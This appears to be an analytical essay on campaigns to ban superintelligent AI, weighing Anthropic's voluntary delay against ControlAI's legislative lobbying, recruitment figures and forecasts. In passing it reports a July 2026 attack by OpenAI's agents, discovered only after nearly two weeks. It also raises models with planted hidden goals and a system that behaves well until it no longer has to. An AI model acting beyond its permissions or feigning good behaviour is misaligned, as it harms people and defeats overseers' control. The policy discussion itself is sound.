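In a comment under StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader imagined that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops superintelligence quickly, and 60% if a less careful rival does. On those numbers, Anthropic would be wrong to stop alone, as the companies argue, because the rival would develop it instead. A treaty that stopped everyone would be safer than racing if it had a better than even chance of holding, assuming that the rival would win if it collapsed, with the same 60% chance of a good outcome. The treaty would need a higher chance of holding if the calculation included the benefits it would delay. Still, a company that is right not to stop alone could consistently lobby for a ban on everyone, which Anthropic does not do.

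Amodei's point about safety research can also support ControlAI. If today's models are an almost endless source of insight, researchers could study them for years without building anything more capable. Amodei's best reply would be that some failures appear only in more capable systems, as happened when the chatbots of 2023 gave way to today's agents. A ban that left existing models available would permit much safety research but might leave researchers unprepared for the systems they most need to understand.

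ControlAI also complains that the companies make vague promises and carry on. Earlier in 2026, after both companies had written about the option of slowing down, it told supporters to judge them by their actions and not to treat such statements as victories. Sanders's office collected older promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely, along with a similar commitment Anthropic made in 2023. In September, the office said none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back them up. That charge is weaker now, because Anthropic has since accepted a delay and let in outside evaluators. But each company chose the length and terms of its own slowdown and can end it at any time.

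The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the race to the top itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks small. He adds that Anthropic, by staying in front, encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind, which weakens the case for leading but not for remaining a serious competitor.

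In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Amodei also treats the Hugging Face attack as a warning, but concludes that developers need more time between models.

### What would settle the disagreement

Much depends on whether researchers can solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. The best evidence would come from independent evaluators with access to how companies train their models as well as to the finished products. If serious misbehaviour became rarer over several generations of increasingly capable models, and evaluators could reliably find hidden goals that another team had planted in a model, Amodei's confidence would look better founded. If fixes kept failing as models grew more capable, ControlAI would have the better case. Anthropic could make its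 promise to stop more credible by saying in advance which results would make it stop.

No such test can be conclusive, since a superintelligent system might behave well until it no longer had to. This uncertainty favours ControlAI and PauseAI if a mistake would be irreversible. Amodei acknowledges that incidents similar to the July attack, but less severe, have happened at other companies, including Anthropic. For now, the attack and these incidents count against the view that developers already have the problem under control.

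PauseAI and ControlAI disagree more about when the law has to intervene. In March 2023, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause because it asked for too little. He warned in TIME that the key thresholds on the way to superintelligence "may not be obvious", so a laboratory might cross one without noticing. If he is right, a ban that takes effect only near the end could come too late, and PauseAI's low threshold is safer. ControlAI's rules on precursors could work, while allowing more useful AI, if dangerous abilities emerge gradually and tests reveal them early.

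Developers' forecasts could help decide this. Before each large training run, a company could publish what it expects the model to be able to do, and outside evaluators could compare the forecast with the result. Repeated surprises would support an early halt, as would a short gap between the automation of most AI research and systems that can overpower governments. Sanders's office notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July, which is already some evidence for caution.

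An early threshold based on training would not stop companies from getting better results from an existing model by giving it more computing power when it answers, as Tan pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum. This loophole remains, even though Tan's suggestion that progress from larger training runs had already stalled has not held up well. ControlAI's focus on what a system can do would cover the loophole in law, but inspectors would have to monitor how companies use their chips as well as how they train new models.

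A temporary halt also might not last long enough to help. PauseAI itself warns that a badly designed pause can backfire, and it expects that training a potentially superintelligent system will eventually cost only a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. To prevent this, it would consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and even the improvement of computer chips. ControlAI's ban would face the same problem, even if it were declared permanent.

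In January, Anthropic's delay will provide a small test of whether a voluntary halt can be tied to safety. It will show that this is possible if the company starts training only after showing that it has met the higher standard it set. If it starts on schedule without showing this, or sooner because a rival has moved ahead, that will support the view that only law can make a halt last. A treaty needs a harder test, which governments could begin before they sign. One team would try to hide a large training run while inspectors from another country looked for it. Repeating the trial with fewer chips and more efficient methods would show how long inspectors could expect to keep finding violations.

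## Whether informing lawmakers has worked so far

Governments have to be interested in a treaty before they can negotiate one or test inspections. ControlAI tries to interest them by briefing legislators. By May 2026, 125 British politicians had signed its campaign statement. That support has since led to debates, a proposed amendment and a bill, but not to a law.

### How a briefing is supposed to lead to a ban

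ControlAI writes to legislators it has never met and asks for a meeting. At the meeting, staff explain the extinction risk and ask the legislator to sign the campaign statement. Miotti and colleagues compare the process to a sales funnel, in which staff count how many people reach each stage and try to raise the number. Staff counted signatures first and later added public declarations, meaning speeches, articles or interviews in which a legislator they have briefed raises the subject. Amendments and bills come after that.

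Gabriel Alfour, who devised the Direct Institutional Plan, argues in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) that most AI policy groups assume persuading politicians is the hard part, so they try to sound respectable and avoid talking about extinction. He calls persuasion "literally the easiest step", because politicians want to stay alive like everyone else. In his view, they lack information. Miotti and colleagues say that in most of their 300-odd meetings, the legislator did not know that the heads of leading AI companies had signed a statement in 2023 calling the risk of extinction a global priority.

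This is also why ControlAI thinks it can win cheaply. American campaigns over abortion or marijuana cost hundreds of millions of dollars because each side spends to cancel out the other. Miotti and colleagues expect a campaign against extinction to face little such opposition and therefore to need less. They describe $50 million a year as "at least an order of magnitude smaller" than the cost of major campaigns, but they put spending in 2024 at about $400 million on abortion and $185 million on marijuana, which is only roughly four to eight times as much.

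The main objection is that ignorance is a smaller obstacle to action than competing interests, since many people want the profits, medicines or military power that more capable AI might bring. A commenter under Alfour's post distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that costs companies a lot of money. Informing lawmakers might be enough only for the first kind. Alfour replied that ControlAI is building a sequence of public actions that get steadily harder. The plan is sensible, but success with the easy actions is weak evidence that the hard ones will succeed, because AI companies have little reason to fight a statement.

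AI companies have good reason to fight a ban. Miotti says that ControlAI's estimate of its chances already allows for more lobbying as companies get closer to superintelligence, and that giving ControlAI more money would not provoke much extra. He notes that Washington lobbyists received nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. A political fund backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was raising more than $125 million to oppose candidates who favour regulation. Spending on this scale supports Miotti's claim that more money for ControlAI would provoke little extra lobbying, but it also suggests that this is an ordinary, expensive political fight.

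In Britain, the companies concentrate on ministers. lgonza and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, compared official records of ministerial meetings about AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025. They counted at least 530 meetings with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers and their officials would negotiate any treaty, so ControlAI has so far spent most of its effort on people with less direct influence over the decision.

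Informing politicians could also backfire. Elon Musk's fear of AI helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and a government that understood how powerful superintelligence might be could decide to build it first. Miotti and colleagues say that governments follow prevailing opinion instead of taking bold positions alone, which should make governments more cautious than a founder. But this helps only if the public fears superintelligence more than it fears losing to a rival country.

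### What the outreach has produced

The share of briefed legislators who signed the statement rose from just over a third in the pilot to about half. According to Andrea Miotti's impact report, the statement had more than 110 British supporters by January 2026. Of the 125 who had signed by 5 May, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

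The one-in-two rate applies only to people who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more receptive than those who ignored the invitation. ControlAI approached every British lawmaker, and about 46 of the 650 MPs (7%) had signed. Recruitment has also slowed, from about eight supporters a month until January 2026 to about five a month from January to May. This may be because the most willing legislators signed first, though staff were also turning to more ambitious requests.

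Signing does not always lead to further action. When ControlAI had about 120 British supporters, it had counted 21 public declarations. Another critic under Alfour's post looked up five MPs from the list and found only one, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, who had spoken about superintelligence. The critic also noted that 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots that February, almost as many as the 35 who had then signed ControlAI's statement. In November 2026, however, Lake was preparing to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026).

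The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. On 8 January, one peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about plans for an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These debates put the request to ministers on the record, but the Lords debates several subjects every working day and cannot make the government act.

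The method has also drawn attention from lawmakers abroad. In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months. Leahy and Alfour testified about extinction risk to the House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025, and Miotti did so in March 2026. In the United States, one or two staff had briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices by the spring.

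ControlAI also gives the public tools for writing to legislators. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which won five to ten signatures by lgonza and the co-author's estimate. Briefings have won far more support.

### How it compares with other British campaigns

lgonza and the co-author also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. They disclose a conflict of interest, since ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer Community and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. Some of the comparisons are loose: Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign from local councillors. Three campaigns are closer matches because they asked MPs to endorse a specific demand. Dividing the number of MPs by the length of each campaign gives the monthly rates below.

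| Campaign | Demand | Length | Supporters | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 16 months | 125, including about 46 MPs | 2.9 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and Nature Bill | About 5.5 years | 246, including 192 MPs | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on the EU | About 12 months | 87 MPs | 7.3 | 3–5 |
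| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | Binding climate law | 3.5 years | 412 MPs | 9.8 | 10–20 |

ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. It looks faster in the original comparison because almost two-thirds of its supporters are peers or members of devolved legislatures. It was also not clearly more efficient. If Zero Hour had one and a half people working on Parliament, it won about 30 supporters per person a year, compared with 31 for ControlAI.

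Still, ControlAI started from a harder position. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began, and 61% of the public wanted an EU referendum before the People's Pledge launched. When ControlAI started its briefings, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on AI extinction risk, according to lgonza and the co-author. Given that start, keeping pace with an established climate campaign is a good result.

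The comparison cannot show how often signatures lead to laws, because the two chose campaigns that were well known and fairly successful. In one encouraging example, the Big Ask, the government put a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it two years later. After 21 months of briefing legislators, ControlAI had a bill that the government opposed.

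### From regulation to a ban

A politician can sign the campaign statement without wanting a ban, since it asks only for binding regulation. In March 2026, ControlAI tried a more specific request by helping Sobel draft an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says it could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

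On 11 September, more than 70 UK lawmakers asked for a ban in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They urged him to support Sobel's bill and use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. All of them were MPs or peers, so they are best compared with the 93 MPs and peers who had signed the statement by May. At most about three-quarters of that group later asked for a ban. If the actual share is close to that, ControlAI has some evidence that it can persuade supporters of a mild demand to back a strong one.

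The government rejected the bill but, Figueiredo reported, was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. It had not introduced the binding regulation that the campaign statement asks for. When asked about AI legislation in July, a minister instead mentioned a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, Breese wrote that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). If ministers eventually offer a modest security law, ControlAI's supporters will have to decide whether to hold out for more.

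Sobel's bill had little chance of becoming law without government support. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness. The Commons had scheduled the second reading, normally the first full debate, for 13 November. It is unclear what happened that day. MPs can block such a bill by shouting "Object", as they did to one bill after another on 4 July 2025, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). On 18 November, Davies's headline still called Lake's forthcoming debate the first in the Commons on regulating advanced AI, which suggests MPs had not debated Sobel's bill.

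The American bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will probably have to reintroduce it.

### How much ControlAI caused

ControlAI wrote Sobel's bill and helped write the shutdown amendment, so it can fairly claim credit for both. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents may well explain some of September's support for a ban, but it cannot explain the amendment or the first 125 signatures, which came earlier. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the British and American bills to growing fears of AI escaping human control.

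Other groups also campaigned. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI for helping with preparation (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In Canada, witnesses from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute testified alongside ControlAI's staff. There would probably have been fewer hearings and debates without ControlAI, but nobody knows how many fewer.

ControlAI could measure its effect when it expands in the United States. With $50 million a year, it expects to have enough staff to meet every member of Congress within three to six months. If it met them in random order, it could compare the public statements of members it had briefed with those of members still waiting.

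### The charge of deception

ControlAI criticises AI experts for softening what they say in public, so it matters whether its own statements are honest. In the discussion under Alfour's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the deepfakes campaign misleading and accused it of using "extremely cherry-picked statistics". He guessed that ControlAI had made it "in bad faith" because the group's real aim was to slow down AI. Alfour replied that the campaign page made specific arguments about fraud and sexual abuse, that a longer report supported them, and that Habryka had not shown what ControlAI exaggerated.

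In another thread, Miotti asked for sources and said that Habryka had made "vague accusations" for years. Miotti added that ControlAI can hardly be hiding its concern about extinction when the subject is on its homepage and more than 130 lawmakers have publicly supported campaigns that mention it.

This is a good defence of the current campaign, but it does not settle the argument about deepfakes. Alfour writes that ControlAI ran its early campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", so concern about deepfakes was not the only motive. That does not prove bad faith, since an organisation can choose a real problem partly because donors will fund work on it.

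ControlAI's use of quotations gives critics a stronger case. In 2023, its account on X showed Amodei with the words "There's a one in four chance AI causes human extinction". Amodei had given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. His estimate covered more outcomes than extinction, and one in four was its upper end. In June 2026, ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* quoted Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying the company would keep building. It left out the rest of his answer, in which he said that Anthropic had no brake pedal and might one day want one. The article was right that Anthropic had not called for a pause, but the omission made its account of Clark's position less accurate.

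### The forecast of a 10% chance

Miotti and colleagues estimate that ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. They say the figures come mostly from "gut feeling", but list six barriers they considered:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
2. Its cautious estimates hold, for instance of how many people an advertising budget reaches.
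3. The approach works at this scale, and donors keep paying if it takes more than a year.
4. The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries.
5. Governments that champion a ban understand the reasons for it well enough to avoid ineffective measures.
6. The United States, China and other major powers join and try to enforce the ban, or a coalition without some of them is strong enough to deter everyone else.

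If ControlAI had to clear all six steps in turn, and had the same chance at each one after clearing those before it, an overall chance of 10% would require about 68% at each step, because 0.68 to the sixth power is about 0.10. An overall chance of 30% would require about 82% at each step.

But the steps are not equally hard. Suppose ControlAI has a 90% chance on each of the first three, which mostly concern its own work and funding. The last three would then each need a chance of about 52% to give 10% overall. That seems too high for the sixth, which requires either agreement between rival superpowers or a coalition able to deter them. If the sixth step has a 10% chance and the others stay the same, the overall chance falls to about 2%. ControlAI's results so far are mostly evidence about the early steps, and the British government, which it has lobbied longest, has rejected its bill.

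A donor might still accept those odds. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing eight billion people and a ban would remove that danger, a 2% chance of a ban would save 16 million lives in expectation. But this result depends heavily on the chance of a ban, which nobody knows well, and a donor cannot tell from the signatures collected so far whether it is 2% or 0.2%.
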